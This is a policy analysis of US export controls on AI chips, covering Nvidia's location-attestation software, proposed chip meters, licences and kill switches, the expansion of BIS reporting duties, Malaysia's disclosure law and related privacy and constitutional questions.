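While its trade association was opposing the bill, Nvidia was building software that does part of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it presented the software as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own processors. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software could show where the hardware was but could not switch it off. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could tell which country a chip was in, but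 did not say whether it would be useful against smuggling.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a small program that the owner installs on each server. According to Nvidia, it sends readings on power, temperature, faults and activity to a cloud service and cannot change anything on the machine. Its code is public, so customers can see what it collects. The service also checks, daily or on demand, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. In this check, called attestation, the chip signs a description of its firmware with a built-in certificate, and Nvidia compares the description with the expected version.

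Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not for the H100 or H200. The demonstration on H100s suggests that this limit comes from Nvidia's service rather than the older hardware.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI processors. Nvidia wants to ensure they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses both communication delays and server readings.

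Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia announced no start date, list of chip models or consequences for refusal, and did not say whether BIS would see the data outside audits. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, about a ninth of the number that BIS approved for China in six months. Honest operators can use it to prove that their chips are where they should be, but it runs on machines that the owner controls, and a dishonest owner has an obvious reason to remove it.

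Some customers may welcome the software anyway. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, complained that honest Malaysian customers now face a new layer of compliance. But he also said his company would gladly promise to install the software if that helped get sales approved.

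The announcement makes it harder for the industry to call tracking impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Both statements could be sincere, since the association also represents smaller chip designers, which may be unable to do what a company with an attestation service can.

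### Meters, proofs, licences and off-switches

Researchers have proposed several functions that would reveal more than location or give outsiders some control over the chip.

A usage meter would count the operations that a chip performs and report a signed total. This would fill a gap in the November rule, which does not account for the length of a rental. An H200 running at its peak 16-bit rate performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. After 90 days, meters on 1,000 of them would record a total of at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirteenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's 10²⁶ threshold for controlling models. BIS could see when a customer was approaching a limit instead of estimating its usage from the size of the contract.

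Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already reports how busy each processor is, which shows that continuous reporting from a large number of chips works. Customers install it to find faults in their own systems, so they have no reason to falsify the readings. A regulator would find such readings harder to rely on, because a company close to a legal limit would have a reason to falsify them.

Proof of what a chip computed could distinguish a shopping recommender from a model of military interest, which neither location checks nor metering can do. In one design, the chip regularly records a fingerprint of the model in its memory, a short code that changes if the model does. The developer later gives an inspector a record of the training run. The inspector repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the run and compares the fingerprints. A mismatch means the record is wrong or incomplete.

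Academic teams have tested parts of this kind of check on small models, but it is far from routine for training runs that use tens of thousands of chips. Rounding can make the results of the same calculation differ slightly between runs, so an inspector has to allow some error, and a cheater could try to hide violations within that margin. The inspector also needs the training data, or a computer that both sides trust to handle it. The attestation that Nvidia sells today proves much less, since a chip with genuine firmware can train any model.

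Under a system of expiring licences, a chip would need a signed digital permit to run at full speed, and would slow down or stop when the permit ran out, even if the chip had gone missing. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects to others. Commercial software uses similar checks. Nvidia's programs for sharing one processor among several virtual machines, for example, slow down if they cannot get a licence. Customers accept this as part of the product, but a smuggler with the hardware in hand would try to defeat the check, so designers would probably have to build it deep into the chip.

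The most drastic proposal is remote disabling, in which an authorised party sends a command that stops a chip from working. If BIS discovered that 800 H200s had gone from Johor to Shenzhen, for example, it could disable them. The Chip Security Act would not require this capability, and Nvidia says its software cannot do it.

An off-switch has limited effect on smuggling because someone can keep stolen chips offline, where they lose access to some services but never receive the command to stop. An expiring licence stops the chip unless a new licence arrives, so it may be more intrusive in daily use. A hospital using its chips lawfully could lose its computers if its internet connection was down when the licence expired.

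### Back doors, costs and lost sales

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records the regulator's claims that the chip had serious security problems and that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions. The regulator's statement gave no evidence of its own. Washington had been debating the Chip Security Act for over two months by then, so the suspicion was understandable even if the claim about the H20 was wrong.

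Nvidia denied having any such functions and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its position makes sense for remote disabling. If one key could stop every Nvidia processor, anyone who stole it could stop them all, including those in American hospitals and banks. No safeguard would remove that danger entirely, and it grows with the number of chips.

The argument is weaker against location checks. A chip that signs a random number gives the landmark no access to the customer's data and accepts no commands from it. The chip does need code that receives outside messages, and that code can contain mistakes. This is a smaller risk, and data centres already accept similar ones when they install remote management software.

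CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, states that it "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The bill's wording is less strict: under the June version, nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that meaningfully undermines its security. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a given area. The bill therefore does not order Commerce to require an off-switch, but another clause preserves any powers Commerce already has under other laws. The August draft ruled out any instruction to "undermine" a chip's security, and the June version added the word "meaningfully".

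Chip companies would pay for the software and for tracking resales, and Commerce would need people to investigate failed checks. Compliance costs seem modest for Nvidia, which already provides Fleet Intelligence for free. They could matter more to a small company that sells a few thousand processors a year, since landmarks and reporting systems cost about the same regardless of how many chips use them. Sharing infrastructure, as CSET recommends, would reduce the burden on small companies.

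The effect on sales is harder to predict. A foreign buyer that doesn't want its chips to respond to an American server may choose Chinese chips instead. The bill would require Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, so a buyer in Malaysia might accept the checks in return for easier licences. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and plenty of foreign chips were available outside the rules. It would first have to try its other export control powers and give Congress 30 days' notice.

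For now, American companies have few Chinese sales left to lose, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The reaction to location checks matters most among buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Since November, most buyers there have needed a licence for advanced chips, whether or not the chips have a location check.

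## Will the reporting duties keep growing?

A buyer in Johor that lets an American server check its chips may reasonably wonder what further conditions will follow. Kellerman writes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that it is easy to imagine location checks turning into a database for US authorities, and that officials could subpoena exporters for the data even without one. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding the controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts".

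Morrison Foerster describes how many transactions the controls cover, and Kellerman describes how much the government learns. One can increase while the other decreases. A total ban on chip exports would be the widest possible control, but it would leave exporters with nothing to report. Permission to export with many conditions attached can produce a lot of paperwork.

Reporting can grow in four directions:

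- more parties have to report
- each report contains more detail
- reports come more often
- the subject shifts from who holds a chip (identity), to where it is (location), to who computes on it and for what (use)

The claim that monitoring expands is worth testing in its looser form, that the duties may be cut at times but will be heavier after several years than at the start. A single repeal is enough to refute the strictest form, that the duties never shrink in any of these directions.

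### The measures from 2022 to 2026

The table lists what the Commerce Department has required, proposed or drafted since October 2022. It leaves out bills that Congress has not passed.

| Measure | Who provides information | What they provide | How often | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, October 2022 | Exporters | Licence applications | Each licensed sale | Yes, widened since |
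| Wider chip limits, October 2023 | Exporters | The same, plus the buyer's ultimate parent and product labels | Each sale | Yes |
| Notified Advanced Computing, October 2023 | Exporters | Chip specifications, buyer, quantity and use | 25 days before a sale | Yes |
| Survey of AI developers, January 2024 | Developers of advanced models | Answers to a mandatory survey | Once | Finished |
| Cloud customer checks, January 2024 | US cloud providers | Details of their checks, and foreign customers' large training runs | Yearly, and within 15 days of a run | Never adopted |
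| Training and cluster reports, September 2024 | US developers and cluster owners | Plans, security and test results | Quarterly | Never adopted |
| Chip-making technology, September 2024 | Companies sharing it abroad or with foreign staff | Use of the permission, and departures of some staff | Yearly, and within 30 days of a departure | Yes |
| Approved data centres, autumn 2024 | Foreign data centres and their suppliers | Certifications and reports, with inspections | On approval and afterwards | Repealed |
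| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Chip factories | Designers' details, sales and vetting answers | Quarterly | Yes, tightened since |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Buyers, exporters and approved data centres | Certificates, chip inventories and customer lists | Each sale or half-yearly | Never enforced, then repealed |
| Diversion guidance, May 2025 | Sellers | Evidence about buyers, kept on file | Each sale | Yes, as advice |
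| 50 per cent rule, September 2025 | Exporters | Checks on who owns the customer | Each sale | Suspended |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Exporters, buyers and laboratories | US sales data, test results and remote users | Each application | Yes |
| Draft worldwide rule, early 2026 | Exporters, buyers and foreign governments | Chip monitoring and government assurances | Depended on the size of the order | Withdrawn |
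| UAE approvals, July 2026 | Nobody, for approved buyers | No licence application | – | Yes |
| Data-centre customer checks, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Customers and their owners, kept on file | Each shipment | Yes |
| Monthly sales reports, November 2026 | Sellers to American-owned buyers in five countries | Parties, parents, chips and quantities | Monthly | Yes |

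Sixteen of the 17 measures ask for information, and the other, the UAE approvals, removes a source of it. Nine of the 16 are in force, one of them only as advice. Of the remaining seven, BIS never adopted two, withdrew one as a draft, repealed two and suspended one, and the last was a one-time survey. The exact count depends on how the rules are divided, but a failure rate of more than a third is high enough to reject the strict claim.

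Reporting duties have grown since October 2022, when the new rule's paperwork consisted mainly of licence applications. Chip factories now report every quarter, some sellers report every month, and suppliers must hold evidence about their customers' customers. These duties go beyond anything BIS enforced before, but the requirements were heaviest on paper in January 2025, under Biden. The rules now in force do not require half-yearly chip inventories or any reporting on exports of model weights.

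Most of the surviving measures apply to sales of chips or chip-making technology to foreign buyers. Most of the failed ones would have required reports on computing inside the United States or covered buyers in nearly every country. The 50 per cent rule is an exception, because it was aimed largely at Chinese companies and BIS suspended it as part of a trade deal.

### Growth in each direction

The clearest growth has been in the number of parties involved. A foreign data centre that only rents out chips had little to do with BIS's paperwork in 2022, but now it must answer its supplier's questions or risk not getting the chips. Chip factories and American testing laboratories have also joined the system.

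The required reports have also become more detailed, and some cover individual employees. One permission lets companies share the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind, with existing foreign staff. A company using it has to tell BIS within 30 days when certain employees leave the job, such as those whose most recent citizenship is Chinese. In a November 2024 comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether this still applied if the employee had since become an American citizen or permanent resident.

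BIS keeps its regular reporting duties in part 743 of the EAR, which has expanded quickly. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 743* lists sections 743.7 to 743.9, on gate-all-around technology, quantum technology and chip factories, and the November rule added 743.10. All four sections date from September 2024 or later. Before then, part 743 had only a few reports, on subjects such as thermal cameras and conventional arms.

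The evidence that reports are becoming more frequent is weaker, because BIS doesn't appear to have shortened the interval for any existing report. Older reports under the Wassenaar Arrangement are half-yearly, the foundry reports are quarterly and the newest sales reports are monthly, but these reports cover different things. The monthly report also replaces a licence application that the seller would otherwise have to file before the sale.

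The reports increasingly cover how chips are used, though this shift has not followed the order critics usually describe. The 2022 rule focused first on the country of delivery, a crude measure of location. Ownership became important in 2023, and rented use in 2025 and 2026. An exporter that relies on the exclusion for recommender systems must now report the customer, the computing power provided and the checks it made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A requirement for regular proof of a chip's physical location, which one might expect to have come first, still depends on Congress.

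### Closing one route after another

The main argument for expecting further growth is that a control usually leaves buyers another way to get computing power. Buyers use it, and BIS then needs a new kind of information to stop them. When BIS restricted sales by destination, Chinese companies could buy through foreign subsidiaries, so exporters had to find out who owned the buyer. When it restricted finished chips, a front company could order them from a factory, so the factory had to investigate the designer. Buyers then turned to renting chips in neighbouring countries, and suppliers now have to ask who is renting them.

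BIS expected to update the October 2023 rules at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It has changed the chip controls in some way every year since.

Two rental routes are still open. The November rule applies its threshold of 12 million TPP to access at one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese firm could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It would have about 111 million TPP in total, more than nine times the threshold, which would suit a firm that only wants to run finished models. No single operator would know the total, so BIS would in practice need a central register to add up rentals across companies. The other route is to rent chips inside the United States. Closing it would require cloud providers to identify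 foreign customers, as BIS proposed in 2024.

Nvidia told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 per cent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The cap looks like an attempt to stay just under the threshold in BIS's more-than-half test for tenants.

The argument explains the pressure for more reporting better than it predicts BIS's response. BIS can leave a route open for years, as it did with rentals after 2009. It can also close one without collecting much information. Dropping the connection-speed condition in 2023 brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and anyone could check the relevant figure on a data sheet. Refusing sales outright also takes less information than approving them with conditions, so the information required increased when BIS allowed H200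 sales to China in January 2026.

### Cheaper computing and old records

A fixed threshold covers more customers as hardware improves. Passing 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, a chip from 2022, but only 223 of Nvidia's B300s, which came out three years later. A B300 is 3.4 times as powerful as an H100 and costs more, though probably nowhere near 3.4 times as much. If chips kept improving at that rate, about 65 of the newest chips would reach the threshold by 2028. A medium-sized software company could rent that many.

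BIS can change its thresholds. The foundry rule's transistor limit was written to rise in 2027 and again in 2029, and the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for model weights could have risen too. In the late 1990s Congress required notice before exports of fast computers to some countries, starting at 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Successive presidents raised the control limits, which reached 190,000 million in 2002, because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. But the 4,800 TPP limit for data-centre chips has not changed since BIS set it in 2022, although Nvidia's chips have become about ten times as powerful in that time.

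Records can also be used in ways that nobody mentioned when companies started keeping them. Suppliers have kept sales files since 2023 to show that they complied with the rules as most lawyers then read them. If BIS's new reading holds, the same files could be used to prove a violation. The ownership checks required since November will create a larger store of information, which tax or sanctions investigators might find useful, though the rule does not provide for sharing it with them.

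### Repeals, lobbying and limited staff

A change of administration has done the most to limit the growth of these duties. Biden's AI order and the AI Diffusion Rule were both gone in practice within four months of Trump's return. But the Trump administration later issued new controls, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the administration's most significant expansion of advanced-computing controls so far. The firm also mentions the president's recent comments about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether they will become policy. It seems easier for a new administration to remove a particular system than to remove the concern about China that led to it.

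Industry lobbying has a mixed record. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from companies and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The Semiconductor Industry Association was less successful with the foundry rule, which BIS tightened in November instead of exempting small chips. Companies probably have more influence when allied governments also object to a rule, and those governments had little reason to object to a quarterly form for chip factories.

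Foreign buyers can also turn to other suppliers, but only slowly. Kellerman notes that the European Union has committed €43 billion to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, and that estimates put it on course for only 11.7 per cent. Much of that output would not be AI chips. For now, a European company that does not want to answer American questions has few good alternatives for training a large model. In South-East Asia, Chinese suppliers are the likelier alternative, and they would matter more if they could make enough chips to meet demand at home and still export.

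BIS's limited staff restricts the growth of reporting duties less than it seems to. Kellerman calls the bureau chronically underfunded, and someone has to read every report. But BIS can require companies to find out more without reading more itself, by telling them to keep the evidence and produce it on request. Most of the growth in November took this form. The staff shortage may therefore explain why the system relies so heavily on files that companies keep, but it doesn't limit how much they can be required to put in them.

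### Trading checks for easier licences

Supporters of better verification argue that it could reduce the burden on honest buyers. If BIS can confirm that a chip is where it should be, it has less reason to examine every sale in advance. A location check would also reveal only roughly where the chip is, whereas a licence application describes the buyer and its plans.

BIS has eased licensing in return for oversight before. In autumn 2024 it set up a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), these data centres might have to admit US inspectors and could be barred from providing large amounts of computing power to countries of concern. Their suppliers would have to obtain certifications from them. The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the five newly listed countries similarly requires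 a monthly report instead of a licence.

But the government can withdraw the easier access it offers in return for verification. BIS rewrote the data-centre programme within months and abolished it in November 2026, so a company that started preparing an application in 2024 would have spent its money on a route that no longer exists. The UAE got easier access without any published verification requirements, which suggests that diplomatic relations can also secure it. A buyer in Japan usually needs no licence, so a location check would only add a duty. The argument for the trade is strongest in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers now need a licence and BIS could relax that requirement.

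### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Other governments have started collecting information themselves. Malaysia has required permits for moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country since July 2025. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. He said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. The Vanguard USA, citing Malaysia's national news agency, reports that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects have begun operating.

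Malaysia's disclosure rule is not yet in force. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027, and that the disclosure duty will cover only processors under US export controls. The ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because most operators had promised their clients confidentiality. Companies that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the computers.

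Electricity figures would help in some cases. An operator that has imported 5,000 H100s needs about 6.4 megawatts to run them at full load in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, so a site that never draws more than two megawatts is either leaving many of them idle or no longer has them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that power use can't show how many chips a site holds, because different chips and workloads draw different amounts. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers, which would make it much easier to trace a chip that turned up in China.

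Malaysia would collect this information for itself, but Johari said that American officials could ask his government for confirmation. BIS considers a government's cooperation when it reviews licences for the five newly listed countries, so Malaysia has a reason to answer them. Johari announced the plan four days before BIS released its rule, so it was not a response to the published rule. The investigation of Megaspeed, which has a Malaysian subsidiary, is a likelier prompt.

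### Paying for tips

In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill that would encourage employees of companies that break the rules to report them. Someone whose original information led to a fine could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. For the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, the award would be between $25 million and $76 million. Informants would not have to be American, so a technician in Johor, Malaysia, could qualify.

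Commerce would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips, including anonymous ones. It would have to decide within 60 days whether each tip was credible and update the informant at least every 90 days. Employers could not punish a whistleblower for a lawful report. If they did, a court could order reinstatement and double back pay.

This would help in cases like Super Micro, where prosecutors accuse a company's employees, because a colleague may notice facts missing from the customer file. The bill requires no new forms or regular reports, but it would probably make companies more careful with those they already file.

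whistleblower.law, which supports the bill, lists the usual objections to such rewards. They may attract false or exaggerated tips, tempt employees to bypass internal compliance departments, burden exporters and leave BIS with more cases than it can handle. The bill answers some of them. Informants must submit their information under penalty of perjury to be paid, and Commerce could bar people who repeatedly file tips that are not credible. Compliance staff generally could not claim a reward unless they had raised the matter internally at least 120 days earlier, with exceptions for urgent cases and obstruction. Fines would finance both the rewards and the running of the programme, according to Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, but in the first years Commerce would have to review tips before many fines came in.

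The Stop Stealing our Chips Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 20 May and reached the House the next day. Congress Docket's page on the bill lists no action since. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the House passes it and the President signs it first.

### Fifty years of bank reporting

American banks offer the longest comparison. Under a 1970 law, they report cash deposits and withdrawals above $10,000 to the Treasury. The government has never raised that threshold, which would be more than $80,000 today if adjusted for inflation. In the 1990s, banks also began filing suspicious activity reports, which require them to judge whether a transaction looks wrong. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required them to verify the identity of anyone opening an account.

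Since 2018, banks have had to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. A law enacted in 2021 also required most small companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all the companies the law had covered.

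Other recent changes have gone in both directions. FinCEN withdrew two proposals on cryptocurrency in October 2026 (National Law Review, *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*, 2026). In November, it and the Federal Reserve dropped a six-year-old plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). But in 2026 an order summarised by PolicyRisk also required money-transfer and similar businesses in listed areas near the southwest border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

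Bank ownership checks, which began as a way to detect money laundering and terrorist financing, have also gained a new purpose. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks no longer have to collect the same ownership details every time a company opens another account. The same proposal affirms that banks may ask about the owners' immigration status and permission to work. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that a future administration or Congress may examine how banks justified collecting this information and whether it was passed to immigration authorities.

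The history of bank reporting supports the looser claim about growth. Over half a century the duties spread to more businesses and required more detail, while the original cash report survived every change of government. The retreats mostly removed the newest duties or stopped proposals before they took effect. Chip reporting has followed a similar pattern in four years. Inflation has also lowered the real value of the cash threshold, so the reporting duty has grown without any decision to expand it. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* (Benesch, 2025) summarises a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. Even $30,000 would be well under half the threshold's original value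 after inflation.

Chip reporting differs from bank reporting in volume and in whom it affects. Banks and other firms filed about 21 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, whereas BIS expected its January 2025 foundry rule to add only about 2,000 filings a year. Officials could read every one of those filings, so they may learn more from a new chip report than from another million bank reports. The chip duties also fall mainly on companies, while bank reporting affects almost anyone with an account.

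Foreign buyers could escape American reporting on AI chips if Chinese suppliers become good enough and have chips to spare, because governments have not agreed common standards for chips. Bank customers largely cannot escape checks by leaving the United States, because most countries apply similar ones under common standards against money laundering.

Congress wrote bank reporting into a dedicated statute, while BIS created most of the chip reports by regulation under a general export law. BIS can drop such rules as easily as it issues them. Chip reporting is therefore likely to grow or shrink faster than bank reporting, unless Congress writes parts of it into law, as the Chip Security Act would.

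Finally, BIS has a weaker reason than FinCEN to raise its threshold, even though keeping it fixed will bring in many more customers. Inflation has reduced the real value of FinCEN's $10,000 threshold by nearly 4 per cent a year since 1970, so banks now report transactions that nobody was worried about when the law passed. Advances in chips reduce the number needed to reach 12 million TPP about ten times as fast, but 12 million TPP still represents the same number of operations per second. A Chinese firm that can train or run a dangerous model with that much computing power in 2026 could do the same in 2030, and better software might let it do more. The case for raising the threshold is stronger if BIS mainly wants to keep Chinese companies behind the leading American ones, because each year 12 million TPP will be a smaller share of the computing power the leaders use.

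## What monitoring reveals, to whom, and what the public can see

Companies must report to the US government, but the public and even cooperative governments learn very little from these reports. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials could not enforce the new US restrictions without basic information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers.

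BIS will soon hold much of that list for new shipments, because sending advanced chips to Malaysia now generally requires either a licence application or, for American-owned buyers, a monthly report. Neither document is public, so more reporting to BIS does not make the system more open. BIS could publish much more about its decisions without collecting anything new.

### Who is exposed

| Who | What the files can contain | Does BIS receive it without asking? |
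|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer | Name, parent company, site, number of chips | Yes, in licence applications and monthly reports |
| Data-centre operator | How it checks customers; for H200 sales to China, also its physical security | In H200 applications; otherwise mostly on request |
| Operator's customers | Identity, owners, computing power rented | In some applications and filings; otherwise on request |
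| Owners and managers | Names, stakes, links to listed companies | Sometimes |
| Certain foreign engineers | Name, employer, next destination | Yes, within 30 days of leaving |

Most of this is commercial information, which companies value because competitors do not have it. An operator's customer list and the size of a customer's rental are trade secrets in this sense. Some of it is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Privacy laws generally protect a shareholder's name but not the number of chips a company rents, so the company has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect that number.

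The operator's customers have the least say. A tenant in Osaka has no contract with the company that sold the chips, and may never learn that the seller has its ownership details. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need information about what customers do for their own clients, and warns that existing rental contracts may not provide it. A software firm might therefore have to name its clients to a cloud company that sells competing software.

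The most personal reports concern employees. Under BIS rules on gate-all-around transistor technology, a company must report the names of certain foreign staff who leave and, if it knows, whether they are going to a country in group D:1 or D:5 or changing employers within the United States. An engineer with Chinese citizenship who moves from a chip plant in Texas to one in Arizona can therefore appear in a government file even if no one suspects wrongdoing.

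The equivalent rule for quantum technology also covers universities, and requires all the information that would be required in a licence application for the person. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether chip companies had to supply those details too. The reporting rules set filing deadlines but no date by which BIS must delete the names.

### What the numbers give away

Even a short report supports further conclusions. Take the 150 eight-chip H200 servers sold to the Denver company's site in Johor:

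- They draw about 1.5 megawatts at full load, before cooling.
- At a rough price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, they cost between $36 million and $48 million.
- At their peak rate, the 1,200 chips would need about 2.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the buyer is almost certainly not training a leading model there.

Johor is next to Singapore, so the location also suggests that the buyer may plan to serve customers in Singapore who need quick responses. If only one building in the district has enough spare power, a reader of the report can also identify the landlord.

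Rental volume over time would reveal more. Suppose a tenant rents 100 H200s for most of the year but 700 for 90 days in the spring. The jump suggests a training run, and the size of the rental puts a ceiling on it:

700 chips × 989.5 trillion operations per second × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A competitor with these figures could guess roughly how large a model to expect and when. The guess could be wrong, since a retailer might rent the same chips for the same 90 days to handle a sales season. BIS does not routinely receive this kind of history, although a usage meter in the chip would provide it.

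Published figures can reveal unpublished ones. To apply for an H200 licence, a company must tell BIS how many units it has shipped to American customers, a figure that investors and rivals would like to know. Anyone can use the approvals published in November and the 50 per cent cap to calculate a minimum for Nvidia and AMD's combined shipments to American customers, provided BIS applied the cap to every approval.

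### When foreign law forbids the answer

Under its November 2026 rule, BIS expects foreign data centres to check whether anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls their customers. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt wants to buy chips, and one of its customers is a Munich company whose founder lives in Shenzhen and holds 20 per cent of the shares. Her name, address and stake are personal data under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

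Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law, so an American obligation does not count. The operator might instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but it would then have to weigh them against the founder's and would normally have to tell her about the processing. If BIS later demanded the file, the operator could not send it on the strength of the demand alone. It would need an international agreement supporting the demand, or another of the regulation's grounds for transfers.

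The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so an operator with a turnover of €600 million would risk up to €24 million. If the operator refuses to answer, its supplier has to resolve a red flag or be presumed to know of a prohibited use. The operator will probably compromise by giving a statement without names, for example that an owner in China holds 20 per cent of one customer. It is unclear whether BIS would accept this, because the rule calls for "sufficient information" about the checks and National Law Review describes a duty to keep records of them.

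Chinese buyers face a harder conflict, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. That ban could cover the customer list that a Hangzhou cloud company must supply to get H200s. Beijing could reasonably treat BIS as a law enforcement body, since the 2018 Act lets officials enforcing the controls carry firearms and make arrests. Chinese officials could then block a purchase by objecting to the customer list, without banning the chip.

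### What the 2018 Act keeps secret

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to withhold from the public any information it obtains in connection with a licence application, a record-keeping or reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the Act. This covers foundry reports and monthly sales reports as well as licences. The subsection otherwise allows secrecy only where a statute permits it, but this exception is so broad that little of that principle remains. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, does not apply to the withheld material, though the Secretary of Commerce can release it by deciding that disclosure is in the national interest.

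The older export law had a similar clause, and ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists it among the statutes that agencies used to refuse freedom-of-information requests. A separate regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, allows agencies to use electronic export filings only for official purposes, which include statistics and export control.

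These protections work mainly against outsiders. Inside the government the Act encourages circulation:

- Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange the information they need for enforcement.
- Other agencies may receive licensing and enforcement information case by case.
- A congressional committee with jurisdiction gets whatever its chair or senior minority member requests.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also has access.

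The Act already allows BIS to share the results of the new ownership checks with tax or sanctions investigators once it has them. Secrecy rules for tax returns and census data still apply, so BIS can share export data with the tax authorities more easily than they can share tax data with BIS.

The Act also does not protect information that BIS never collects. If a server maker in Taipei holds the ownership records of a data centre's customers, only its contracts and local law protect those records. Since November, much of the most sensitive material has been in records like these.

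### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Companies can invoke it, but courts give them less protection than they give individuals. The closest precedent for regular reports is California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), a challenge to the law that requires American banks to report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court held that making banks keep records was not a search or seizure, because the government still needed legal process to obtain them. It also upheld the requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000, because the reports were specific and related to a legitimate purpose. It did not decide the depositors' claims about those domestic reports, because none had shown that their transactions would be reported.

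The monthly chip report would probably pass this test easily. It has defined fields, covers a defined kind of sale and concerns foreign commerce, where the Court recognized broad government power. But Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, two of the justices who voted to uphold the bank reports, warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise serious constitutional questions. A duty to send BIS every cloud customer's name and activity would be much closer to what concerned them.

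Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing punishment. The Court left the duty to keep registers in place and said that a subpoena would be enough to inspect them if the owner could contest it.

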